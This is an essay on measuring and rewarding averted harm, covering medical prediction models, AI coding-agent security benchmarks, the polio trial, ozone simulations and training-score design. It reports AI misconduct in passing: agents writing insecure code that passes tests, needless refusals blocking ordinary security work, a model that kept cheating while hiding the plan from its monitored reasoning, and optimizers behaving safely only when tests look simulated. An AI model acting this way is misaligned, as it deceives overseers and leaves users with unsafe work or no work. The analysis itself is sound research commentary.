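Software that decides how fast to charge a company's delivery vans might be scored each morning on the number of vans ready to leave. It will then charge them all as fast as possible, even if slow charging would make the batteries last years longer. More nights of training would not change this, because each night's score is final long before a battery wears out. Managers benefit from the same delay when they skip maintenance and are promoted during the "grace period" that Repenning and Sterman described.

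The warehouse robot could injure workers immediately and often without any effect on its score, which counts parcels moved. Stopping for a worker takes a few seconds and so lowers the score, while an injury lowers it only if it also delays a parcel. The technician whose bonus covered output but not maintenance had the same kind of incentive.

Coding agents can face several of these problems at once. An attacker may exploit a security hole months after the code passed its tests, and the software's users are the ones who lose money or privacy. The tests may not have included any attacks.

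### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The best-known example of data from a protected world comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

The most accurate models were neural networks, which learn complicated patterns that people can't easily read. On one set of records, given a patient who had died and one who had survived, a neural network rated the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But the researchers were also testing a program that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other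 patients.

The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients without asthma. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their death rate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The hospital's records contain the 5% and the 10%, but not the 20%, which is counterfactual. A model trained on those records will therefore rank asthma patients as the safer group. Training it on ten times as many patients would make its estimate of the 5% more precise but would not correct its error about whom to send home.

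The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they decided against using them because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially careful treatment, which would have made their risk look lower in the data. The researchers preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same error about asthma, because they could see the error and correct it by hand.

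Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, and it too rated asthma as protective. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can see that the asthma rule is dangerous because it contradicts medical knowledge, but a less surprising error could go unnoticed even in a readable model.

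In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally receive. But it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment, because that decision depends on how patients would fare without that care.

### Predictions that look wrong because people acted on them

The pneumonia researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the neural networks. Once a hospital uses a prediction model, the predictions can change treatment, which can change the record people use to judge the model. Lenert and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a model can then look wrong because it prompted successful prevention.

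Suppose a model estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of death, so it expects 200 to die. Doctors respond with extra treatment that halves the risk, and 100 die. Anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will conclude that the model overstated the risk by a factor of two. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, and a computer can act on that wrong conclusion automatically.

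If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the model will estimate the risk for similar patients at 10%. Doctors who reserve the extra treatment for patients above 15% will stop giving it to them, and deaths will return to 200 in every 1,000. The next round of retraining will raise the estimate to 20% again. Each version of the model accurately describes the patients it was trained on, but every other version leads doctors to withhold a treatment that works.

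The opposite error is harder to notice, because it makes the model look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model can harm patients even though its predictions are accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an illustration. A model trained on past records predicts that a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival. A machine could supply oxygen to the patient's blood, but the hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction. The hospital then retrains the model on records in which such patients never received the machine, and their predicted survival falls further.

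As with the rumour about Merton's bank, the prediction comes true because people act on it. The illustration shows why accuracy is a poor test of a model that guides treatment, though not how often hospitals make this mistake. If doctors give extra treatment to everyone the model rates as high-risk, and those patients still die at the predicted rate, the treatment has probably achieved nothing.

### How people and language models learn about rare losses

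People who learn from their own results make a mistake similar to the reward-trained system's in the safeguard example. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles, with small real payments. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making the choice that counted.

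One of the six choices closely resembles a decision about a safeguard. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

The main reason is that the students stopped sampling too soon. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each gamble. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds. When that outcome was bad, these students chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the other students.

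Only 25 students answered each version of each problem, but the pattern matched an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, in which people learned by making repeated choices. Psychologists have argued about whether unlucky samples explain the whole effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that people underweight rare events more than sampling error alone would explain. The dispute hardly matters for the safeguard example, because short samples alone can make protection look wasteful.

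Hertwig and colleagues suggested that this could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children has probably never seen one. Experience encourages prevention in this case because it makes people neglect a rare side effect, but it discourages prevention when the rare event is the disease itself.

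Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) tested them on repeated choices with feedback and found that they showed biases like people's but learned differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) presented risky choices to 20 language models, either as stated odds or as a history of past outcomes. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, behaved differently from ordinary conversational ones, so a result for one type may not hold for the other.

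These experiments show how a finished model responds to a history of outcomes it is given, but not how reward-based training changes a model's habits. Code written by AI offers more relevant evidence about training, although that evidence is indirect.

### Code that works but is not secure

Some programmers now practice vibe coding, in which they describe the software they want, let a coding agent write it, and accept the result with little review. They can see right away whether the software works, but they usually notice a security hole only when somebody exploits it.

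*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 tasks from real open-source projects. In each case, a human programmer had once written a feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. One set of hidden tests checked that the feature worked, and another checked for the old flaw. The system that solved the most tasks, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of them, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About four in five of its working solutions therefore contained the flaw.

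One task was to write a function that checks passwords for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent's version gave correct answers, but in some cases it returned them faster when a username existed than when it didn't. An attacker could use the time difference to find out who had an account. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the difference, and functional tests would still pass.

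Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the same tasks and excludes solutions that an agent copied or remembered from the real fix. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the Claude 4 Sonnet system scored 55.3% for working code and 7.8% for working and secure code in February 2026. By September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 87.2% and 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1% in a separate report (Compagna, 2026). Endor Labs sells tools that make AI-written code safer, so it has an interest in showing that the problem persists, but researchers without that interest have found much the same.

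In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, without mentioning security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best result for code that was also secure was 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 24.7% to 46.2%.

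| Agent's model and test | Works | Works and is secure | Working code with the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Compagna) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Compagna) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reminder (Wu and colleagues) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reminder (Wu and colleagues) | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

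Models score higher on tests with simpler tasks, but their progress is uneven. The security company Veracode asks models to write short pieces of code and checks the code for four kinds of flaw. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the average pass rate rose from 56% in Veracode's previous results to 62% in October 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73%. Nearly all of the gain came from one kind of flaw. On cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people visit, the average pass rate rose only from 15% to 18%.

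None of these figures shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao's team chose tasks that human programmers had got wrong, so the original human code would have scored zero for security. The figures also don't apply to ordinary code, most of which offers fewer chances to make a security mistake. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. It examined 200 publicly available applications, nearly all of them written by AI, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. But it didn't compare them with similar applications written by people.

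The results also don't show why the code is insecure. Wu's team suggests the cause could be that developers train agents to pass tests, and the pattern of results fits that explanation. Agents did best on memory safety, where protection is part of writing good code, and solved 34% of those tasks securely. They did worst where safety depended on an unwritten policy, such as which information to withhold from a visitor. Fewer than 1% of those attempts produced code that was both working and secure.

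Agents may also write insecure code because they learned from human code with the same flaws, or because they don't know how to avoid them. The improvement after a one-sentence reminder suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reward-based training to isolate its effect, but these studies compare finished products. Zhao's team found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced about twice as much working code as Gemini 2.5 Pro in one set-up, while the security of its working code improved much less. This evidence is also only suggestive, since Google may have changed many things between the two models.

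### Can general knowledge replace experience of the harm?

An obvious objection to the safeguard example is that its optimizer knows only its own scores. People fit smoke alarms without having lived through a fire. A language model has learned from text that includes accident reports and security manuals, so it could recognise that a safeguard is worthwhile without experiencing the harm.

Even modest prior knowledge can outweigh a great deal of uneventful experience. Suppose the system starts with knowledge equivalent to having seen one loss in 100,000 earlier episodes. After 10,000 quiet episodes of its own, its best estimate is one loss in 110,000, or about 0.09 points per episode. That is still nine times the 0.01 points per episode it gives up for the safeguard. Bringing the estimate down to 0.01 would take 900,000 quiet episodes, and the chance of a run that long without a loss is only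 about 1 in 8,000. Similarly, Hertwig's students were more than twice as likely to choose the certain small loss if they had read the odds.

Coding agents sometimes use their knowledge in this way. In one of Compagna's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 had to make a home-automation program's error log available over the network. The original version, written by a human, had let anyone on the network read the log, which could contain private information. The agent read the surrounding code, found that the simplest method would bypass the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. Endor Labs had told it to follow good security practice but had not mentioned this flaw.

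But a system can have the knowledge and still fail to use it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in five real projects, where a careless solution would let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. They set the same task in two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and mostly omitted it in the other.

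All five models wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure, by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers then asked the agents to review their own faulty code, and the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so ignorance can't explain most of these failures. When asked to explain the code instead of review it, the agents mostly said they had followed an example elsewhere in the project.

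This weakens the objection without refuting it. A system with general knowledge can assign value to a safeguard it has never needed, but reward-based training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if the system could have explained why that behaviour was risky. If agents that skip a safety check pass the tests slightly more often, training will favour skipping it. The strength of this effect depends on how often the training tasks reward skipping the check, and on whether developers also reward protection, for example by adding security tests to the score.

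An agent also has to know about the particular hazard. Wu's reminder brought three of the four agents to about 50% on memory safety and some other common flaws, but their results stayed close to zero on flaws that leak private information or let an attacker send requests through the server. An agent may know in general that programs should protect private data, but not know which data a company's customers expect it to keep private.

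### When the score rewards too much caution

An observed-outcome score can also produce over-prevention if it counts the harm but undercounts the value lost by preventing it. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind is dangerous, and that answering a dangerous one does 100 points of damage. Answering them all does an average of 0.1 points of damage per request. If a useful answer is worth 1 point to the person who asked, the system should answer. But if its score deducts only 0.05 points for a needless refusal, it will score better by refusing every request.

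Programmers similarly complain that coding agents sometimes surround a simple operation with error handling for failures that can't occur. We would expect this if, in training, a crash lost all the marks for a task and unnecessary code lost none. The extra code makes the program harder to read and maintain, and real faults may be harder to find if errors are suppressed instead of stopping the program. The complaint is common, but it doesn't establish that this scoring causes the habit, because agents could also have learned it from code written by cautious human programmers.

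Some attempts to make agents more careful have reduced their usefulness. When Zhao's team told an agent to list the likely security risks before starting, the share of tasks with secure, working code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. The team suspected that the agent had concentrated on security and neglected parts of what the user wanted. This loss may be shrinking, since Wu's reminder improved security far more and left the amount of working code almost unchanged for most of the newer models.

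Caution can also be indiscriminate. Sun's team found that, compared with telling agents to follow the project's style, warning them not to copy bugs from existing code reduced both the harm from insecure examples and the benefit of secure ones. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general instead of learning to tell good code from bad.

Needless refusals can even block preventive work. Wu's team reports that Claude Fable 5 failed some tasks because Anthropic's safety system rejected them, although the tasks asked only for ordinary software features. In 2026, developers tried to check their own open-source program for security holes with two leading coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The developers completed part of the review with other companies' models.

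The refusals were plainly excessive for those developers. The policy behind them is harder to judge, because a request to find security holes in a program can look the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker. The companies can count the customers who complain, but not the attacks that the refusals averted.

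## Methods for measuring harm that was averted

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many attacks were averted, although they can't count them directly. To do this, they compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the preventive measure, using methods such as a comparison group, a simulation or a deliberate test. If people or machines are rewarded for a high estimate, the method's usefulness also depends on whether they can raise the estimate without protecting anyone.

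### The 1954 polio vaccine trial

A randomised trial uses chance to create a comparison group. In 1954, American researchers tested Jonas Salk's vaccine against polio, a viral disease that paralysed some of the children who caught it. In about half of the trial areas, children whose parents had volunteered them received either the vaccine or salt water, and neither the families nor the doctors who diagnosed them knew which. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* gives the results for those areas.

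| Group | Children | Cases of paralytic polio | Cases per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Salt water | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Not inoculated, mostly because parents had not volunteered them | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |

If the vaccinated children had been paralyzed at the same rate as the salt-water group, they would have had about 115 cases of paralysis. They had 33, so the vaccine averted about 82 cases, or a little over 70%.

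The children who were not inoculated had much less polio than those injected with salt water, although neither group received the vaccine. According to Meier, in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, volunteers tended to come from better-off families. Polio hit such families harder because poorer children usually caught the virus as infants, while their mothers' immunity still protected them. Comparing the vaccinated children with those who were not inoculated would have put the vaccine's effectiveness at only 54%. Comparing one year with the next could have been even more misleading. Meier points out that reported polio fell by more than two thirds between 1931 and 1932 without an effective vaccine.

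Even this trial was too small to measure the vaccine's effect on deaths. Four children in the salt-water group died of polio and none in the vaccine group, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 16. The trial also could not guarantee the quality of vaccine made later. Soon after the results came out, Cutter Laboratories, which had not supplied the trial, released batches containing live virus. They caused 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. A manufacturer could exploit this limitation by taking more care over the trial batches than over later ones, so that it passed the trial without providing the protection.

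Some dangers cannot be studied in a randomised trial because there is only one case to observe. The world has one atmosphere, and the date change to 2000 happened once. Researchers could have randomly chosen which firms repaired their computers, but such a trial would not have shown what happens when failures spread from one firm to another. For rare harms, a trial is also often impractical because of the sample size it would need, as calculated earlier.

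### Simulating the world without the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later banned them. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which CFCs had instead kept increasing by 3% a year. In the simulation, nearly two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and the midday sun in Washington could burn skin in five minutes.

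*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) also accounts for the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. Nature Asia reports the study's estimate that, without the protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The resulting carbon dioxide would have warmed the planet by an extra 0.5 to 1.0°C. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C, which includes the warming from CFCs themselves, since they are also greenhouse gases.

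Scientists have better reasons to trust the ozone simulations than most models of what would have happened without a preventive measure. They can measure the chemistry in a laboratory, and it does not depend on what people believe, whereas Covid-19 modellers had to guess how frightened people would behave. They can also run the ozone models with actual CFC emissions and compare the results with observed ozone levels. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the loss of ozone in 1974, about a decade before scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica.

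The simulations represent human behaviour mainly through the 3% growth rate, which UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* says Young's team also used. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 to 2065 multiplies CFC use by ten, while growth of 1% only roughly doubles it. People would also probably not have kept making CFCs once they were getting sunburnt in five minutes. Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* reports that Young hoped the world would never have reached the state he simulated. The simulations are therefore strong evidence that unlimited CFC use would have wrecked the ozone layer, but weaker evidence of how much harm this particular treaty averted. A more realistic comparison might be with a similar treaty ten or twenty years later.

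The models also omit some effects. *It's official*, a blog post about Newman's paper, notes that the simulation did not include the sea-surface warming that the extra CFCs would have caused. Someone could make a treaty look more valuable by assuming faster growth, so it helps if modellers publish results for several growth rates.

### Counting precursors to nuclear accidents

Damage to a reactor's core is so rare that analysts can learn little from accident counts about whether a country's reactors are getting safer. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which analyses incidents that could have led to such damage. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed as unavailable, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose an incident leaves two independent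 backup pumps, either of which could cool the core, and each fails one time in 100. The chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, but if only one pump were left, the chance of losing cooling would be 1 in 100. The programme classes an incident as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Analysts can also estimate how much risk a safeguard averts by running the model with and without it.

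In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt, so the incident would add nothing to a count of accidents. The programme's analysts estimated that this and other faults had added about 6 in 1,000 to the plant's chance of core damage over a year.

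The estimate depends on the risk model, which may leave out a shared cause of failure, such as the tsunami that disabled most of the Fukushima plant's emergency generators in 2011. It also depends on people finding and reporting faults. Davis-Besse's operator later admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about inspections of the reactor lid, and paid $28 million. Outside inspectors are useful because an operator can keep its precursor count low by not looking for faults.

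### Causing the failure on purpose

Organisations can also create the dangerous conditions themselves when they are ready for them. In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its computers. If they get in, and the same attack fails after a repair, the company can see directly what the repair does.

Similarly, the video service Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any trouble. In September 2014 Amazon, which rents computers to Netflix, had to restart many of them at short notice. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 did not come back, but the service stayed up because automatic systems replaced the failed ones. This suggests the deliberate shutdowns had worked, though nobody knows how Netflix would have fared without them.

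Cryptographers try to break new methods before anyone relies on them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no working system used yet. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that a full attack like this is easy to check, because whoever finds it can share code that anyone can run to confirm that it recovers secret keys from a weaker version of the scheme.

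When testers find nothing, they have ruled out only the attacks or failures they tried. Some failures are also too dangerous to provoke. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine could keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut.

Announced tests are easy to cheat on. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Random tests of systems in ordinary use, such as those Netflix runs, are harder to cheat on.

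### Recorded forecasts and the cryptography warning of December 2026

Writing a forecast down stops people from changing their account of what they expected once they know the outcome. It doesn't, however, show what would have happened without the preventive measure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the details. The companies say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the NSA, which specialises in codebreaking, had urged industry to upgrade quickly. Eight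 large technology companies supported them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which gave no deadline.

If the switch to new encryption goes well, people may later dismiss it as they dismissed the Year 2000 repairs. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a "Y2K-style upgrade" without the years of planning and testing. Whether the switch was needed will be harder to judge than it was for the Year 2000 repairs, because a spy who breaks encryption has every reason to hide it and the victim may never find out. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read once they can. Ten years without a reported attack would therefore be weak evidence that the hurry was unnecessary.

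An evaluator in 2036 would need several facts that are easiest to record now.

| What to record now | What was public by 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Which methods are weak, and what an attack would cost | Nothing official; some outside experts suspect a widely used elliptic-curve method |
| When each organisation would otherwise have switched | 2029 for Google; "several years out" for Anthropic and OpenAI |
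| The chance of a working attack by particular dates | No probabilities, only that there is no immediate threat |
| The likely damage on the old and new timetables | No figures |
| The cost of hurrying, including any outages | No figures |

Reports disagree about the current federal timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a presidential order in 2026 moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that the order gave agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST, the agency that sets civilian standards, plans to publish a faster timetable soon, so someone should record the current one before then.

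The companies have good reason to keep the attacks secret, but they could still write a full description and publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. When they later released the description, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the original. Their announcement does not include a hash.

Forecasters should also separate the chance of an attack from the damage it would do. How quickly banks stop using a particular method has little effect on whether somebody demonstrates an attack on it by the end of 2029, so evaluators can score that forecast whatever the banks do. The damage does depend on how quickly banks switch, and nobody will observe what it would have been on the old timetable. Organisations that switch late could serve as a rough comparison group if someone records why they were late.

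Suppose an agency writes that there is a 20% chance of a working attack by then, and that it would do $100 billion of damage on the old timetable and $10 billion on the new one. Hurrying is then worth

0.2 × ($100 billion − $10 billion) = $18 billion,

which would justify spending an extra $5 billion. If the chance is only 2%, hurrying is worth $1.8 billion and the same spending is over-prevention. One quiet outcome could not settle which figure was right. But if the agency gave a 20% chance to each of 20 unrelated attacks and none occurred, the probability of that result on its own figures would be about 1%.

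Expert opinion is also worth recording at the time, since people may later remember only the panic. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company briefed on the findings, called the matter serious, while a former NSA official called it a strategic priority and not an emergency.

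Many warnings are too vague to score. Intelligence agencies quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* and more than 100 companies in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) gave the time left in "months", which could mean three months or thirty.

A forecaster who wants credit for prevention can exaggerate the damage expected without it, because no one can test that estimate directly. A good record on forecasts that evaluators can check is some reassurance, but an accurate forecaster could still exaggerate estimates that can't be checked this way.

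### Putting averted harm into a training score

Machine-learning developers also need to know what would have happened without a safeguard. In the earlier example, a safeguard that reduced the score by 0.01 points per episode averted a loss of 10,000 points, but the loss was too rare to appear in most training runs.

In a simulation, developers can make the loss 1,000 times more frequent and count it as 1,000 times smaller. It then occurs once in 100 episodes and deducts 10 points, so the average loss is still 0.1 points per episode. But 10,000 unprotected episodes include about 100 losses, so the system can learn that the safeguard is worthwhile. Frank, Mannor and Precup proposed a method of this kind for reinforcement learning in 2008. If the developers forgot to shrink the loss, the system would learn to give up as much as 100 points per episode to avoid it.

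The developers still need a source for the true frequency, such as accident records. An optimizer can also do well in the simulation without being safe outside it, either by exploiting the simulator's mistakes or by learning to take precautions only in situations that look simulated. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the second trick into their cars, but an optimizer could learn it without anyone intending it.

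Developers can also set an explicit limit on expected harm. The system then tries to earn the highest reward it can while keeping its average harm below the limit. One common method subtracts a penalty,

score = reward − λ × (harm − limit),

and raises λ while harm is above the limit. This tells the system how much harm is acceptable, but doesn't help it to estimate the harm. If no loss occurs in training, the measured harm is zero and a system without the safeguard satisfies any limit. Counting near misses as harm helps, because they are more common. Even then, the optimizer gains nothing by staying well below the limit, so it will tend to use up the whole allowance. A limit on the average also permits rare disasters, since 0.1 points per episode could mean a loss of 10,000 points once in 100,000 episodes.

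A more direct approach is to score the steps a system takes as well as the result. If developers add 0.1 points whenever the system uses the safeguard, the score favors keeping the safeguard even if the loss never occurs. Scoring only results can miss faulty reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that 14% of the previous best system's correct answers to mathematics problems rested on faulty reasoning. The rate was 3.4% for their own best system, which learned partly from feedback on its steps.

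However, a system can take precautions that don't protect anything. A coding agent rewarded for writing security tests, for example, could write tests that always pass. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. When the penalty was strong enough, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. Developers can make such evasion harder by checking that a precaution works, for instance by attacking the code, rather than checking only that it was taken.

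### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Developers may also want to know how often a finished language model would produce a dangerous output that it has never produced in testing. If the chance is one in a billion per request, testers who try a million requests will almost certainly see no such output, but a service that handles ten billion can expect about ten cases.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how likely a small language model is to produce a rare output. One method searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for how rarely those inputs would occur naturally. Another records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme cases, so it doesn't need to find a trigger. On one model, searching had an average error score of 2.2 at best, compared with 3.8 for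 extrapolation and 6.5 for always guessing the same probability. On another model, the scores were 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9.

Searching has a serious weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs it often finds no trigger, and its estimate then collapses to zero. The same paper describes breaking a rare event into more common stages. If 1 input in 100 brings a model past a first threshold, 1 in 100 of those passes a second, and 1 in 100 of those produces the output, the overall chance is

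0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million,

and testers can estimate each stage from a few thousand samples.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of requests a model receives in use. For each test request, they calculate the chance of a harmful output, even if none appears. They then use the highest of these chances to predict how risky the riskiest requests will be among up to 1,000 times as many. They could predict how often especially risky requests would occur even when the test contained none. The predictions depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate. An alternative curve that moderately underestimated the highest chances led to severe underestimates of how often such requests would occur.

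Developers can estimate averted harm by testing how often a model produces dangerous outputs with and without a filter. If the rate is one in a million requests without the filter and one in 100 million with it, the filter averts about 990 dangerous outputs over a billion requests (1,000 − 10). This assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which may not be true if attackers are looking for weak spots.

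Training a model to minimise such an estimate could also lower the estimate without lowering the danger. Wu and Hilton describe this as a general form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it fail. If the estimator can't find certain triggers, the training does not push the model to stop responding to them, and the estimate can fall to nearly zero while the failures remain. Developers can keep a second estimator out of training and use it only to check the result, but the check becomes less reliable each time they use it to pick the best-scoring model.

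## Whether fixing visible failures is enough to keep protection in place

Estimates of averted harm are hard to make and easy to inflate, so it would be convenient to do without them. People could let managers, governments and machines pursue whatever is measurable, and change the measure only after something visibly goes wrong, just as the fix-on-failure approach to computers repairs them only after they fail.

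### Correcting the score as you go

Supporters of fixing visible failures expect an optimizer to damage something that its score leaves out. They also expect people to notice, object and change the score so that the neglected good recovers, so they think nobody has to list everything of value in advance.

The mathematician George Dantzig went through this process in the 1950s, when he used an early computer to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the machine recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for common sense, having lost only time to the bad plans.

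Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI with badly specified goals will cause a catastrophe, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations also test a system on less critical work before trusting it with important decisions, so one that took instructions too literally would fail early. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises their view of history as an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

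Narayanan and Kapoor don't think correction always works. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell which product was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want people to gather evidence early.

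Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study correction mathematically. In their model, several goods compete for limited resources, and a machine's score covers only some of them. One example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that

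*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100.

Suppose all four start at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. A machine scored only on revenue and quality will raise those two to about 7.1 each and cut the other two to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

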